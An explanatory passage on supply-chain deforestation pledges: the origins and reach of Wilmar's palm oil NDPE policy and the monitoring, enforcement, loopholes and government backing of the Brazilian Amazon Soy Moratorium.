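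Nobody knows what share of buyers is enough. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, ran their economic model with three assumptions. Under the strictest, the rule stopped clearing only where committed companies handled at least 75% of a municipality's soy exports. The municipalities where the moratorium's signatories reached that level contained just 10% of Brazil's forest. The signatories had a 90% share of Amazon soy, but large parts of the Amazon have no soy farms, so a soy rule could not have done much there.

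### How Wilmar came to its policy

Palm oil traders never signed a joint pact like the soy moratorium. Wilmar made its no-deforestation pledge first and alone, although its chairman, Kuok Khoon Hong, had spent months trying to avoid doing so. The fullest accounts are a Bloomberg story carried by Malay Mail (2015) and Grist's *48 hours that changed the future of rainforests*.

In June 2013, smoke from land-clearing fires in Indonesia gave Singapore its worst recorded air pollution. On television, the American campaigner Glenn Hurowitz blamed Wilmar, which bought from so much of the industry that it could have changed how other companies behaved. Wilmar replied that it did not burn land and that none of the fires were on its own plantations. Kuok wrote Hurowitz an angry letter, and within weeks the two were meeting in Singapore. Scott Poynton of The Forest Trust, who had already negotiated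 with Nestlé and Golden Agri-Resources, joined the talks.

Investors and customers were also pressing Wilmar. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had sold its shares in the company in 2012, and in 2013 it disclosed that it had sold out of 23 palm oil companies. Kellogg had just announced a joint venture with Wilmar to make snacks in Asia. Campaigners protested outside Kellogg's headquarters and questioned its chief executive about Wilmar on investor calls. The chief executive phoned Kuok and asked him to end deforestation in Wilmar's supply chain.

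According to Wilmar's chief sustainability officer, Jeremy Goon, Kuok had made up his mind by July or August. But Kuok wanted his rivals to adopt the policy too, and that autumn he brought them together with Unilever, the biggest buyer of palm oil. Three participants told Bloomberg that Unilever pressed for higher standards without offering to pay more for the oil. The producers objected to halting all new plantations. The talks produced a weaker document, the Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto, which Wilmar did not sign.

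In late November Kuok still said he would commit only if Cargill and another large trader, Musim Mas, did the same. Poynton argued that waiting for consensus gave the most power to whichever company wanted to do the least. At a tense dinner on 4 December, Poynton and Hurowitz threatened to concentrate every attack on Wilmar, but promised to bring in its competitors later if it went first. Kuok's final offer was to sign if they could get Unilever.

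The two accounts differ on what happened the next morning. In Malay Mail, Unilever's head of procurement, Marc Engel, tells the negotiators that Unilever would join. Grist describes hours of discussion in which Unilever refused to break with the rest of the industry. But Unilever was about to award a large palm oil contract, and Engel offered to make Wilmar's part of it conditional on the new policy. Wilmar accepted, went back to its original, stricter draft and published it that night. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Wilmar International announces no deforestation policy on palm oil* (2013) reported the following day that the companies had also signed a memorandum of understanding.

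Kuok denied that activists had forced the decision and said sustainability was good for business. Most of the detail comes from Hurowitz and Poynton, who had reason to emphasize their own part. Still, by Goon's account, the company had been persuaded of the policy for at least four months without adopting it. The contract probably led Wilmar to act, because it gave the company some assurance that its most important customer would not punish it for moving before its rivals. In the soy pact, the traders had given each other that assurance.

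### What the policy required

The "no deforestation" part of Wilmar's *No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation Policy* (2013) protects forest that stores a lot of carbon and areas of high conservation value, which need not be forest. Surveyors sort vegetation into classes, from dense forest to bare ground. Companies may not clear young regrowing forest or anything denser, but they may plant on young scrub and land that is already open. They may not use fire to prepare land.

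"No peat" rules out new planting on peat of any depth. Peat is waterlogged soil made of partly decayed plants, and it releases large amounts of carbon when growers drain it. Plantations already on peat could stay, but Wilmar promised to manage them better and to consider restoring some of the land when the palms reached the end of their productive life.

"No exploitation" forbids forced and child labor, caps the working week at 60 hours and requires at least the legal minimum wage. It also lets communities with legal or customary rights to land refuse a new plantation on it.

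Wilmar's entire policy applied to its own operations and to every third-party supplier. It would have achieved very little if it had covered only Wilmar's own operations. The company was already following many of the rules on its own plantations, which produced less than 4% of the palm oil it traded and refined, according to a Greenpeace figure reported by edie, a sustainability news site. The rest came from outside suppliers, including more than 800 mills.

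The clause also meant that clearing one new block of forest put the sales from all a supplier's older plantations at risk, much as in the last column of the toy example, because Wilmar's main sanction was to stop doing business with the supplier altogether. Wilmar later stressed that the policy applied to whole corporate groups, and from January 2019 it required suppliers to confirm their commitment in writing (Wilmar 2018). If the policy had covered only individual subsidiaries, a group could have cleared forest through one and sold to Wilmar through another.

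Wilmar's policy was in some ways more forgiving than the soy pact, which permanently barred newly cleared land. It gave suppliers until the end of 2015 to comply with every provision. Wilmar promised at once not to "knowingly" buy from companies that were clearing forest or peat, but a supplier caught doing so could keep its contract by taking immediate steps to fix the problem. Only serious repeat offenders were certain to be excluded.

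### How the policy spread

Golden Agri-Resources and Cargill soon made similar promises about their suppliers. Within a year, according to Grist, every major palm oil trader had done so. Wilmar's example made it hard for the others to keep claiming such a policy was impossible. It probably lowered their costs too, because many mills sold to several traders, and a mill that had to satisfy Wilmar could supply Cargill under much the same rules. A trader that held out could have bought the oil Wilmar rejected, perhaps at a discount, but it would have been an obvious target for the next campaign.

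Twenty-nine company groups with NDPE policies owned 74% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia by November 2017. Ten Kate and colleagues found that the share had risen to 83% by April 2020, after six more groups adopted policies. The eleven largest refiners all had one by then. When the researchers counted only refiners that put their policies into practice by disclosing their suppliers and running a working complaints system, the share was 78%.

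The 83% estimate is more than six years old, but there does not seem to be a newer one. Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026) still relies on it. *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation*, from the shipment-tracing project Trase, gives a similar figure using a different measure. It finds that companies with zero-deforestation commitments handle more than 85% of the Indonesian exports the project can observe.

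Some growers responded to pressure from refiners. Eagle High Plantations and Austindo Nusantara Jaya stopped work in disputed areas after buyers with no-deforestation pledges intervened, according to Eco-Business' *Consumer pressure to ditch deforestation begins to reach Indonesia's oil palm plantation*, which drew on a 2016 review of growers. The effect did not always last, and in 2018 the refiner IFFCO dropped Austindo as a repeat offender. In 2020, Ten Kate and colleagues judged that 16 of Indonesia's 21 largest growers were complying with the rules on forest and peat, though they also credited government measures and low palm oil prices for the decline in clearing.

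### Where the traders' hold is weak

Palm oil milling is much less concentrated than refining. For *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders*, Chandra, Grabs and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,541 growers in 73 villages in Sumatra. Almost all (97%) were in areas that supplied refiners with zero-deforestation commitments, but only two-thirds were near mills whose owners had made one. Where growers knew which mills took their fruit, a village sold to more than three mills on average.

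Indonesia also has more mills than its fruit supply can keep busy, so a mill that turns fruit away may lose it to a nearby mill. The soy traders solved this problem by acting together. The study found very little sign that committed mills were excluding smallholders, which is good for the smallholders but suggests that the mills were not enforcing the rule very strictly. Growers also had little to gain from complying, because committed mills did not pay a better price.

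Refiners without commitments can sell to buyers who have no forest requirements. One large outlet is Indonesia's biodiesel program, which the government supported with about $2.1 billion over the five years to 2020. The program had no environmental standard for selecting suppliers. Three refiners without NDPE policies were due to provide 19% of its fuel in 2020, and one of them, Darmex Agro, planned to use nearly all its refining capacity for the program. Even so, most of the fuel was to come from committed companies such as Wilmar. Growing domestic demand weakens the rule mainly because it lets the remaining refiners stay in business without Western customers. Indonesia's domestic use of palm oil rose from 32% of production in 2018 to 44% in 2022, according to Trase.

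India is another outlet. In 2019, refiners without NDPE policies used 71% of the crude palm oil that India imported. Some of this oil was still covered, because at least 49% of the imports came from exporters with NDPE policies. Ten Kate and colleagues estimate that no policy covered between 2.8 and 5.5 million tonnes.

Exporting has also become less concentrated. The four largest exporters of Indonesian palm oil had 68% of the market in 2015 but 59% in 2020, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), which also found that the fastest-growing small traders often lacked strong commitments. By the logic of the toy example, losing a few points at the top of the range matters more than it might seem.

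Perhaps the most serious long-term problem is that the customers who care about deforestation buy a shrinking share of both crops. Villoria and colleagues show that China's share of Brazil's soy exports rose from 68% in 2011 to 82% in 2017, while the European Union's fell from 18% to 9%. China's share of Indonesian palm oil exports rose from 11% in 2013 to 14% in 2022, when it was the largest foreign buyer, while the European Union's fell from 17% to 10%. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom together bought only 9% of Indonesia's production in 2022.

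Traders that sell to China can still be bound by the soy moratorium. China's COFCO signed it, and most companies that ship Brazilian soy to Europe also ship it to China. As long as keeping verified beans separate costs more than applying one standard to all beans, a minority of demanding customers can set the rule for the whole trade. But as that minority shrinks, a trader loses less by supplying it separately with verified beans, or by giving up the European market entirely.

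## How the soy rule was monitored and enforced

The traders had to know which farms grew soy on newly cleared land before they could refuse to buy it. They relied on satellite maps, a shared list of farms and a yearly audit. The system was good at finding soy fields on new clearings, but much weaker at tracking beans that traders bought through intermediaries.

### The wording of the rule

*10-Year of Soy Moratorium in the Amazon* (Souza, Piatto and colleagues, 2016) reprints the main terms the traders agreed to in May 2016. Members of the two trade associations promised not to sell, buy or finance soy from land in the Amazon biome deforested after July 2008. They also promised to refuse soy from land that IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, had embargoed for deforestation, and from places on the labor ministry's list for slave-like working conditions. From the 2017–18 season, they would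 buy only from farms in the rural land registry. The promises bound only the traders, so farmers could still sell to any company outside the pact.

The moratorium replaced its original cutoff of July 2006 with 22 July 2008, a date taken from the revised Forest Code. The Code used that date to decide which farmland counted as already established, and it pardoned most illegal clearing before then. The new cutoff applied from the 2014–15 season, and the monitors recalculated the two previous seasons to match.

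After the first two years, the parties renewed the pact for a year or two at a time. In 2016 they agreed to keep it until it was "no longer necessary", without setting a test for when that would be. This probably made the rule a stronger deterrent, since farmers had previously been able to clear land and hope the pact would soon expire. But companies were still free to leave.

### The Soy Working Group

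The Soy Working Group, known in Brazil as the GTS, ran the moratorium. Its first members were the trading companies and environmental groups such as Greenpeace. The federal government joined in 2008, and the state-controlled Banco do Brasil, a major farm lender, later took part. The French supermarket chain Carrefour represented European soy customers. Souza and colleagues do not list growers as members, although the 2006 plan had included them.

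The group set the criteria and reviewed the results each year. Agrosatélite, a Brazilian mapping company, did the satellite work. Imaflora, the Brazilian nonprofit that published Souza and colleagues' history, coordinated the audits of traders' purchases.

### From deforestation map to blocked sale

Each season's check started from PRODES, the government's yearly map of Amazon deforestation. Analysts at INPE, the national space research institute, make the map by examining satellite images and recording clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. Agrosatélite then narrowed the map to places where large-scale soy farming was likely. *Monitoramento da Moratória da Soja por imagens de satélites* (2022), the methods supplement for the 2021–22 season, shows how much land remained at each step.

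| Land under review, 2021–22 season | Area cleared since August 2008 |
|---|---|
| Whole Amazon biome | 9.12 million hectares |
| The 116 municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy | 3.89 million hectares |
| Clearings of 25 hectares or more on private properties in those municipalities | 2.51 million hectares |

The 116 monitored municipalities had 98% of the biome's soy. The private-property rule excluded indigenous lands, conservation areas and land reform settlements. A clearing smaller than 25 hectares counted once it and neighboring clearings, including those from later years, totaled 25 hectares, so growers couldn't avoid the rule by clearing land in small pieces. In 2020–21, clearings under 25 hectares made up 37% of the deforested area in the monitored municipalities before monitors combined neighboring clearings, and 13.5% afterwards.

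The criteria exclude some of the other 72.5% of the biome's cleared land because of its ownership or the size of the clearing, whether or not soy grows there. The supplement therefore overstates its case when it describes all of that 72.5% as having no evident connection to soy.

A soy field is nearly bare before planting and very green a few months later, while forest stays green all year and pasture changes less. Until 2018–19, Agrosatélite measured this change in greenness with an index that was about 0.4 for soy, 0.2 for regrowing forest, 0.15 for pasture and 0.05 for standing forest. Other annual crops can have values close to soy's, so analysts confirmed each field in sharper images. From 2019–20, they mapped soy across the whole biome by eye and overlaid that map on the clearings.

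The monitors then inspected every clearing separately, including those where the first map showed no soy, using up to 20 satellite images from the season. In 2020–21 they inspected 10,947 clearings. Before the 2013–14 season, they also photographed fields from aircraft. They stopped because there were too many clearings, flights were hard to organize, and the satellite images were good enough.

Where the analysts found soy, they checked older images to confirm that the land had been cleared after the cutoff. Agrosatélite's *Soy Moratorium* (2022), the report on the 2020–21 season, records that this step removed 662 hectares. INPE then audited the results. The audit was only partly independent, because INPE had also made the deforestation map and its auditor, Marcos Adami, had written early papers on the monitoring with Agrosatélite's director.

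The monitors next compared the fields with property boundaries in the land registry and drew up a list of farms and their owners. Traders loaded the list into their purchasing systems and refused to buy from those farms or lend to them. After the harvest, outside firms audited each company's purchases. Representatives of the environmental groups and the trade associations reviewed the audits and sent the companies questions and recommendations. Souza and colleagues do not mention any penalty for a company that bought from a listed farm.

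### How accurate was the detection?

Agrosatélite's 2020–21 report gives no error rate, so the best evidence of its accuracy comes from separate academic maps. Kastens and colleagues mapped Mato Grosso by satellite with about 80% accuracy, but they classified much coarser images automatically and tried to distinguish several cropping systems. Agrosatélite's field-by-field inspection should have been more accurate, though how much more is unknown.

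For the 2019–20 season, Lourençoni, Silva Junior and colleagues (2021), in *Advance of soy commodity in the southern Amazonia with deforestation via PRODES*, found 108,411 hectares of soy on post-2008 clearings in Mato Grosso's part of the Amazon, while the working group's figure was 84,623 hectares. The study also counted public land, which may explain some of the difference.

When Lourençoni and colleagues replaced PRODES with a deforestation map from Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, their estimate fell to about 46,000 hectares. Switching maps changed their estimate by more than the difference between the two teams' counts.

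### A farm with 40 hectares of new soy

Suppose a farm in Mato Grosso has 400 hectares of soy on land cleared in the 1990s. In June 2012 the owner clears another 40 hectares of forest, grows rice there for a season, and then sows soy in October 2013.

PRODES shows the clearing, which is above the 25-hectare minimum, and the 2013–14 images show soy on it, so the farm goes on the list. At Brazil's average yield of about 3.5 tonnes per hectare, the new 40-hectare field produces about 140 tonnes a year. But the block applies to the whole property, so the signatories must refuse the crop from all 440 hectares, or about 1,540 tonnes.

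The 2016 text refers only to soy from deforested "areas", so the practice was stricter than the wording. The 25-hectare minimum applied only to the size of the clearing, so even small amounts of soy counted. Agrosatélite's list for 2020–21, for example, includes 0.8 hectares of soy on a 620-hectare clearing in the municipality of Cláudia.

Soy grown on land cleared after 2008 made up 2.5% of the biome's soy area in 2020–21, but the whole-property rule blocked an estimated 10% of production, about two million tonnes, so roughly three-quarters of the blocked soy came from land that met the cutoff.

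The methods supplement describes only one way for an owner to get off the list, which was to prove that the monitors had made a mistake. Most appeals failed, but an owner could try to show that the crop was not soy, for instance because it was still rice, or that the land was first cleared before 2008 and PRODES had recorded only a later clearing of the regrowth.

Waiting did not help either, because the cleared land stayed barred. But the monitors checked for soy again every season, so it seems the owner in the example could have resumed selling the older fields' crop after switching the 40 hectares from soy to another use, such as pasture.

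The traders later proposed a softer rule for the 2024–25 season. They would refuse only the soy from the cleared field if the owner had a permit for the clearing, and would still block the whole property if the owner had none. This would have required a way to estimate how much each field produced, since beans from old and new land look the same.

It would also have helped very few farms. ABIOVE's *Ocorrencia de ASVs em Areas da Moratoria da Soja* (2025) compares clearing permits with the properties on the 2022–23 list. The Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG, 2026) cites ABIOVE's finding that 97% of the deforestation on the blocked properties was unauthorized. The pact therefore mostly penalized clearing that was already illegal.

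### How much soy broke the rule

The monitors found no violations in the samples they took in 2008–09. Later surveys covered far more land, and the area of soy planted on clearings where the moratorium barred it grew every season from 2012–13, the first season with figures based on the 2008 cutoff.

| Season | Soy on land cleared after July 2008 (hectares) |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 11,197 |
| 2013–14 | 20,467 |
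| 2014–15 | 28,768 |
| 2015–16 | 37,155 |
| 2016–17 | 47,365 |
| 2017–18 | 64,316 |
| 2018–19 | 88,234 |
| 2019–20 | 107,674 |
| 2020–21 | 147,112 |

Accounts of the pact often give the 2018–19 figure, 882 square kilometers (88,200 hectares), as the figure for 2018. By 2022–23, soy on barred clearings had reached 250,000 hectares, according to UFMG, and the traders were blocking 2,000 properties, or 5%. Its share of the biome's soy area had risen from about 1% in 2015–16 to more than 3%.

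These running totals count a field again every season it grows soy, so they overstate how much forest farmers were clearing for soy each year. The biome's soy area grew by about 444,000 hectares between 2019–20 and 2020–21, and 39,438 hectares of that growth (9%) were on land cleared after 2008. Before the pact, nearly 30% of the growth was on newly cleared forest.

But the barred area grew by 37% in that season, and 60% of the increase was on land cleared in the previous four years. Agrosatélite took this as a sign that the owners had cleared it for soy. Sixteen municipalities accounted for 76% of the barred area, and Feliz Natal, in Mato Grosso, for 18% alone.

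The traders said that companies outside the pact bought this soy. Signatories had about 87% of the Amazon soy market in 2020–21, which left 13% for other companies. If 10% of the region's soy came from blocked farms and none of it reached a signatory, it would have made up about three-quarters of what the other companies bought. That is possible, since blocked farms had few other outlets. But the 87% and 10% figures are rough, and some blocked soy probably reached signatories through middlemen.

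### Soy bought through someone else

The list worked best when a trader bought directly from the farmer. Many small and medium farms have no storage of their own and sell through a cooperative or storage company. The owner in the example could also pass the crop to a neighbor whose farm was not on the list. The trader would then see only the neighbor's name, or the cooperative's.

*Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2022) estimated what share of their soy the largest traders in South America bought through intermediaries. The share ranged from 12% to 42% among the companies with enough data. The estimate covers Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay together, so the share in the Amazon could be quite different.

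Traders had good commercial reasons to buy through intermediaries. Doing so saves them from making contracts with many small farms. Standard soy contracts specify oil content, moisture and damaged beans but not where the beans grew, so a trader can fill an order from almost anywhere. Cargill was mapping its direct suppliers' farms, but for indirect suppliers it reported only the silo or cooperative where it bought the soy. COFCO's sustainable sourcing policy applied only to direct suppliers.

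Souza and colleagues found that the moratorium's audits hardly tested indirect purchases. Auditors checked whether the contract contained a moratorium clause or whether the supplier had signed a declaration. Neither shows where the soy came from, so a cooperative could sign in good faith and still mix in beans from a blocked farm.

In 2016 the traders promised to look for "feasible solutions" for monitoring indirect suppliers, which committed them to very little. Some intermediaries joined the Soy Working Group in 2021, and recruiting more of them is a priority, according to Agrosatélite's report. Recruiting intermediaries was probably the most promising approach, because a cooperative knows its members and could check them against the list before mixing their beans.

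Audits of direct purchases began in 2010, but the working group suspended them for two years after 2013. During that time, outsiders had little way to tell whether traders were following the list. The registry data behind the list was also incomplete, and the monitors could not always identify a property's owner.

### Clearing that the rule did not cover

PRODES maps the loss of forest, not savanna. Parts of the Amazon biome are savanna, especially in the northern states of Roraima and Amapá, where most new soy replaced savanna vegetation. The monitors recorded no barred soy in Amapá in 2020–21 and only 38 hectares in Roraima, but these figures are a poor measure of how much natural vegetation growers had cleared. PRODES also generally leaves out regrown forest, so an owner could usually clear it again and plant soy without appearing on the list.

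The edge of the biome was also uncertain. The working group used a 2003 government map at a scale of 1:5,000,000, on which one millimeter represents five kilometers. A much more detailed map released in 2019 would have brought 52,325 hectares of post-2008 clearings into the biome and moved 16 of the soy fields on barred land out of it, but the group was still using the old boundary in 2021–22.

Perhaps the pact's largest gap was that it covered only soy. If the owner in the example had used the 40 hectares for cattle or corn, the traders could have bought everything from the older fields. The owner could even have planted soy on an old pasture and cleared forest for a new one. According to research by Florian Gollnow and others, cited by Lourençoni and colleagues, this kind of indirect clearing within the same property accounts for more than half of the deforestation linked to soy expansion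 since 2013.

Souza and colleagues thought the soy rule was worth keeping despite such gaps, and argued for similar agreements on cattle, corn, rice and cassava.

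## What the Brazilian government contributed

The traders and campaign groups announced the moratorium in 2006 without the federal government, although their monitoring depended on INPE's deforestation map from the start. The government joined two years later. By then it was also running its own, much broader effort against Amazon deforestation, so it is hard to say what a voluntary pact could have achieved without the state.

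### How the government joined

In June 2008 Brazil's new environment minister, Carlos Minc, agreed with the soy traders to extend the moratorium by a year. The month before, he had replaced Marina Silva, a well-known defender of the Amazon, and environmentalists feared that the government was siding with farmers. Deforestation was also speeding up as grain prices set records. Nicolaci da Costa reported for Reuters in *Brazil throws weight behind Amazon soy ban* (2008) that the forest had lost about 1,120 square kilometers in April alone. Joining a popular agreement was probably a quick way for Minc to show his commitment to protecting the Amazon.

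According to Greenpeace, Minc said the government was "entering the process now" and would register and license every rural property in the Amazon biome. The traders needed that registration to identify who owned the soy fields that satellites detected.

The Environment Ministry joined the Soy Working Group, and INPE's staff ran the satellite analysis. The group's report on the 2011–12 season, *Moratória da Soja* (Grupo de Trabalho da Soja, 2012), lists INPE's Bernardo Rudorff as technical coordinator. Rudorff later ran Agrosatélite, the private company that took over the mapping, so that company also drew on expertise from a public institute.

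Banco do Brasil joined the soy moratorium in December 2010. Mongabay's *Brazil's largest national bank signs zero deforestation pact for Amazon soy* (2010) describes a new requirement that farmers seeking credit certify the origin of their soybeans. Lourenço (2011) reported that by the following October the bank, the country's largest rural lender, had stopped lending to some soy growers. Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov (2024), in *Regulatory politics and hybrid governance*, found that it withheld credit from any farm on the moratorium's blocked list, though they mistakenly call it Brazil's central bank. This closed a way around the pact, since farmers whom the traders refused to finance might otherwise have borrowed from the bank. A state-controlled bank was also now enforcing a private rule stricter than federal law.

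The parties extended the pact indefinitely in May 2016 at the Environment Ministry, where they signed the document and the minister, Izabella Teixeira, ratified it, according to Diniz (2016). The ministry promised to give soy municipalities priority in the land registry and to promote Brazil's sustainable soy programs abroad. It also promised that IBAMA, the environmental agency, would inspect the soy fields on barred land and report to the group. Nearly all the clearing on blocked farms was unauthorized, so IBAMA could also use the monitors' list to identify likely offenders.

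### Why companies and officials both wanted the arrangement

Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov interviewed people from 26 organizations, including traders, campaign groups and government bodies, in 2019 and early 2024. They explain the pact using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws reduced their competition. In the soy pact, the environmental groups had the moral aim and the traders the commercial one.

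The companies told the researchers that they wanted to protect their reputations and keep their European customers. It suited them to leave the government out at first, because officials might have slowed the talks and the companies could end a private agreement whenever they liked. Once the pact was running, official support made it more convincing to buyers. In an anniversary statement from the Soy Task Force (2016), another English name for the working group, ABIOVE president Carlo Lovatelli said the industry's relationship with the ministry was essential to giving foreign consumers "a positive message concerning Brazilian soy".

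Officials said that public institutions ought to provide data and help control deforestation, and that their support gave the pact legitimacy. They also had a financial motive: one told the researchers that the government could align its forest projects with the pact and attract money from international donors. In 2008 Norway committed up to 6 billion kroner to the Amazon Fund if Brazil reduced deforestation, according to the Norwegian government's *The Moratorium on soy in Brazil is extended*. But some people worried that the pact would get the credit for what public policy had achieved.

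The interviews took place at least eleven years after the government joined, so later events may have influenced people's accounts of their motives. The theory is also better at explaining why such an alliance forms than why it lasts, as Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov acknowledge.

### The government's own measures

The government began acting well before the pact. Between 2003 and 2006 it created protected areas and indigenous lands covering 487,000 square kilometers, or 12% of the Amazon biome, according to Souza and colleagues. In 2004 it launched the Action Plan for the Prevention and Control of Deforestation in the Legal Amazon (PPCDAm), which combined monitoring, inspections and land-use planning.

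That year INPE also started DETER, a satellite system that sends rapid alerts to IBAMA. Traders can use the yearly PRODES map to decide whether to buy a later harvest, but inspectors need faster alerts to reach a clearing while people are still cutting. Annual deforestation fell from about 27,000 square kilometers in 2004 to about 19,000 in 2005, the year before the moratorium began.

The government added credit rules and a list of priority municipalities in late 2007 and 2008. The pact used some of these measures directly, while others put separate pressure on the same landowners.

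| Public tool | What it does | Connection to the soy pact |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | Maps Amazon deforestation once a year | The starting point for the pact's monitoring |
| DETER | Sends rapid alerts to IBAMA | No direct connection |
| IBAMA embargoes | Forbid the use of illegally cleared land | Signatories had to refuse soy from embargoed areas |
| 2008 credit rule | Ties farm loans to environmental compliance | Banco do Brasil checked the pact's blocked list as well |
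| Priority municipalities | Tighten the rules where deforestation is worst | Some were also municipalities that the pact monitored |
| Rural land registry | Records the boundaries owners declare | Helped monitors find the owner of a field |

The credit rule, Resolution 3.545 of the National Monetary Council, applied throughout the Amazon biome. It restricted borrowing by farms that broke the Forest Code and required them to prove compliance before they could borrow again. The economist Juliano Assunção and others estimated that it prevented 2,700 square kilometers of deforestation between 2009 and 2011. The Amazon lost about 21,000 square kilometers in those three years, so the rule would have reduced clearing by a little over a tenth.

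Inspections became more effective partly because IBAMA worked closely with state prosecutors. In Pará, prosecutors helped enforce IBAMA's embargoes by approaching the meatpackers and supermarkets that had bought beef from illegal sources. Like Greenpeace, the prosecutors found it easier to pressure a few buyers than thousands of ranches.

### The list of priority municipalities

A presidential decree of December 2007 created a public list of the municipalities with the worst deforestation. The environment ministry chose them by their total cleared area, the area cleared in the previous three years, and whether deforestation had risen in at least three of the past five years. The first list, in January 2008, had 36 municipalities, and the ministry had added 14 more by 2012. Landowners in listed municipalities had to get precise, certified maps of their properties before they could apply to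 clear forest legally. To get off the list, a municipality had to register at least 80% of its eligible land and keep yearly deforestation below 40 square kilometers. Only six had done so by 2012.

Cisneros, Zhou and Börner (2015), in *Naming and Shaming for Conservation*, tested whether the list reduced deforestation. They matched listed municipalities with unlisted ones that had similar characteristics before 2008, and compared how deforestation changed in the two groups between 2002 and 2012. They couldn't compare municipalities just above and below a cutoff because the ministry never published how it weighed its criteria. Three municipalities on the first list didn't meet any of the criteria.

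For example, suppose yearly clearing falls from 100 square kilometers to 40 in a listed municipality and from 50 to 30, or by 40%, in a similar unlisted one. The same percentage drop would have left the listed municipality with 60 square kilometers of clearing. Under the study's method, the list's estimated effect would therefore be a reduction from 60 to 40, or one third.

Cisneros and colleagues found that the list reduced deforestation considerably. An effect remained after they accounted for inspections, land registration and farm credit, all of which the list might have changed. They suggest reputation was part of the reason. The ministry had put public pressure on mayors, much as Greenpeace had on McDonald's. In Paragominas, in Pará, local leaders started a campaign to register land and reduce deforestation after the municipality appeared on the list, partly to repair its image.

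But the listed municipalities were hard to match with unlisted ones because they had some of the highest deforestation in the Amazon. Clearing might have fallen faster there anyway from such a high starting point, and IBAMA was already targeting them before 2008. The soy pact also affected some of them. Porto dos Gaúchos, in Mato Grosso, was on the first list, and the pact's monitors were checking it for soy in 2011–12.

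### The rural land registry

Mato Grosso and other Amazon states set up their own rural land registries before the federal government combined them into a national system, the CAR. An owner draws the property's boundaries on a map and marks the areas that the law protects, such as the legal reserve and the forest along rivers. People without formal title can register too.

Owners enter this information themselves, so the registry could grow much faster than if officials had surveyed every farm first. Declaring a boundary also makes the owner responsible for what happens inside it. In 2011–12, before the monitors could look up owners in the registry, they had to visit every property where they had found soy on barred land and then confirm the owners' names with public agencies.

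The traders' promise to buy only from registered farms gave soy growers a commercial reason to register, so the pact helped build the public registration system it relied on.

However, registration doesn't prove ownership, and two people can claim the same land. If monitors find soy where two claims overlap, blocking both farms could punish someone who had no part in the clearing, but blocking neither would let the soy be sold. State agencies are supposed to check the entries, but years after the 2012 law they had fully checked only a small share.

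Some land claims are false. Up to 28.7 million hectares of soy-suitable forest in the Amazon is public land that the government has not assigned a purpose, according to Rausch and colleagues. Speculators can register parts of it as their own, clear the forest and hope the government later gives them title.

The whole-property rule also depends on property boundaries. The owner of the 440-hectare farm in the earlier example could register the 40 newly cleared hectares as a separate property in a brother's name. The monitors would then block those 40 hectares but not the other 400. Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov report that the working group had begun to track properties owned by relatives of blocked owners, evidently because it worried about such arrangements.

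The monitors' registry data had gaps partly because, in 2016, the monitors relied on public databases in Mato Grosso and Pará that lacked the latest entries in the national system. Registration alone also does not seem to be enough to stop clearing. Cisneros and colleagues cite a study of its effect on deforestation that found ambiguous results.

### The amnesty of 2012

Congress revised the Forest Code in 2012 after twelve years of argument between large farmers and environmentalists. The revision pardoned illegal clearing before July 2008, most generously on small properties, which can be as large as 400 hectares in parts of the Amazon. Owners of small properties did not have to replant the reserve they had lost. Owners of larger properties still had to make up the shortfall, but could do so by protecting forest elsewhere. The government would suspend their fines if they joined a compliance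 program.

The owner in the earlier example cleared 500 of 1,000 hectares in 2003 and was left 300 hectares short of the legal reserve. Under the new law, this owner could keep farming all 500 hectares by protecting 300 hectares of forest on another property. The owner had to enter the land registry to qualify, so even people who had broken the law had a reason to have their land mapped under their names.

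The danger was that owners would expect another amnesty. Deforestation rose by about a third between 2012 and 2015, from 4,600 to 6,200 square kilometers a year. Souza and colleagues say the new law and delays in carrying it out created a climate of tolerance, though they do not separate the effect of this tolerance from other causes. The pact was stricter about land cleared after 2008. Owners could eventually settle a breach of the Forest Code, as Rausch and colleagues point out, but they could never make that land eligible under the pact.

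### Did the pact depend on weak enforcement or strong enforcement?

Some of the people Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov interviewed saw the pact as a response to the state's failure to enforce its own laws. Good evidence supports this view. Souza and colleagues write that large landowners in the early 2000s knew they could get away with clearing more than the Forest Code allowed. Rausch and colleagues estimate that even now, as many as a quarter of the Amazon's soy properties have illegal deforestation. Under the pact, farmers could lose the buyers for that season's crop even if the state was unlikely to make them pay a fine.

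Evidence also suggests that the pact worked because the state had become more effective. Deforestation was falling before the traders signed, and Oberthür cites research that attributes more than half of the reduction in this period to public enforcement. The pact also seems to have depended on state monitoring. Interviewees said it covered only the Amazon partly because PRODES already operated there, while other regions had no comparable system.

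These explanations are compatible, because the state was much better at detecting deforestation than at punishing it. The traders used public data to impose a penalty that the courts and IBAMA often could not. But most of the forest was outside the soy trade's reach, and only the government could stop people from clearing it.

Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from 2019 to 2022, is the closest thing to a test of the government's contribution. His government deactivated PPCDAm, and he dismissed INPE's director in August 2019 after disputing the institute's deforestation figures. But INPE kept publishing the PRODES map, and the companies and campaign groups kept the moratorium going.

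Deforestation in the Amazon rose from about 750,000 hectares in the year to July 2018 to about 1.3 million in the year to July 2021. The Amazon lost about 3.4 million hectares of forest in the last three of those years, while the area of soy on land barred by the moratorium grew by only 59,000 hectares between the 2018–19 and 2020–21 seasons. That soy area had been growing by more than 35% a year before Bolsonaro took office, and it grew no faster afterwards, although the yearly increase in hectares was larger. Farmers often wait a few years before planting soy on cleared land, so these figures miss some of the effect. Over the next two seasons, however, the area grew by about 30% a year, which was still below the rate before Bolsonaro.

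So the pact could survive a federal government hostile to environmental rules, as long as the public data kept coming. It probably limited how much newly cleared land went directly to soy, but it could not replace inspectors across the rest of the Amazon. One interviewee thought the pact may also have had less effect without strong enforcement.

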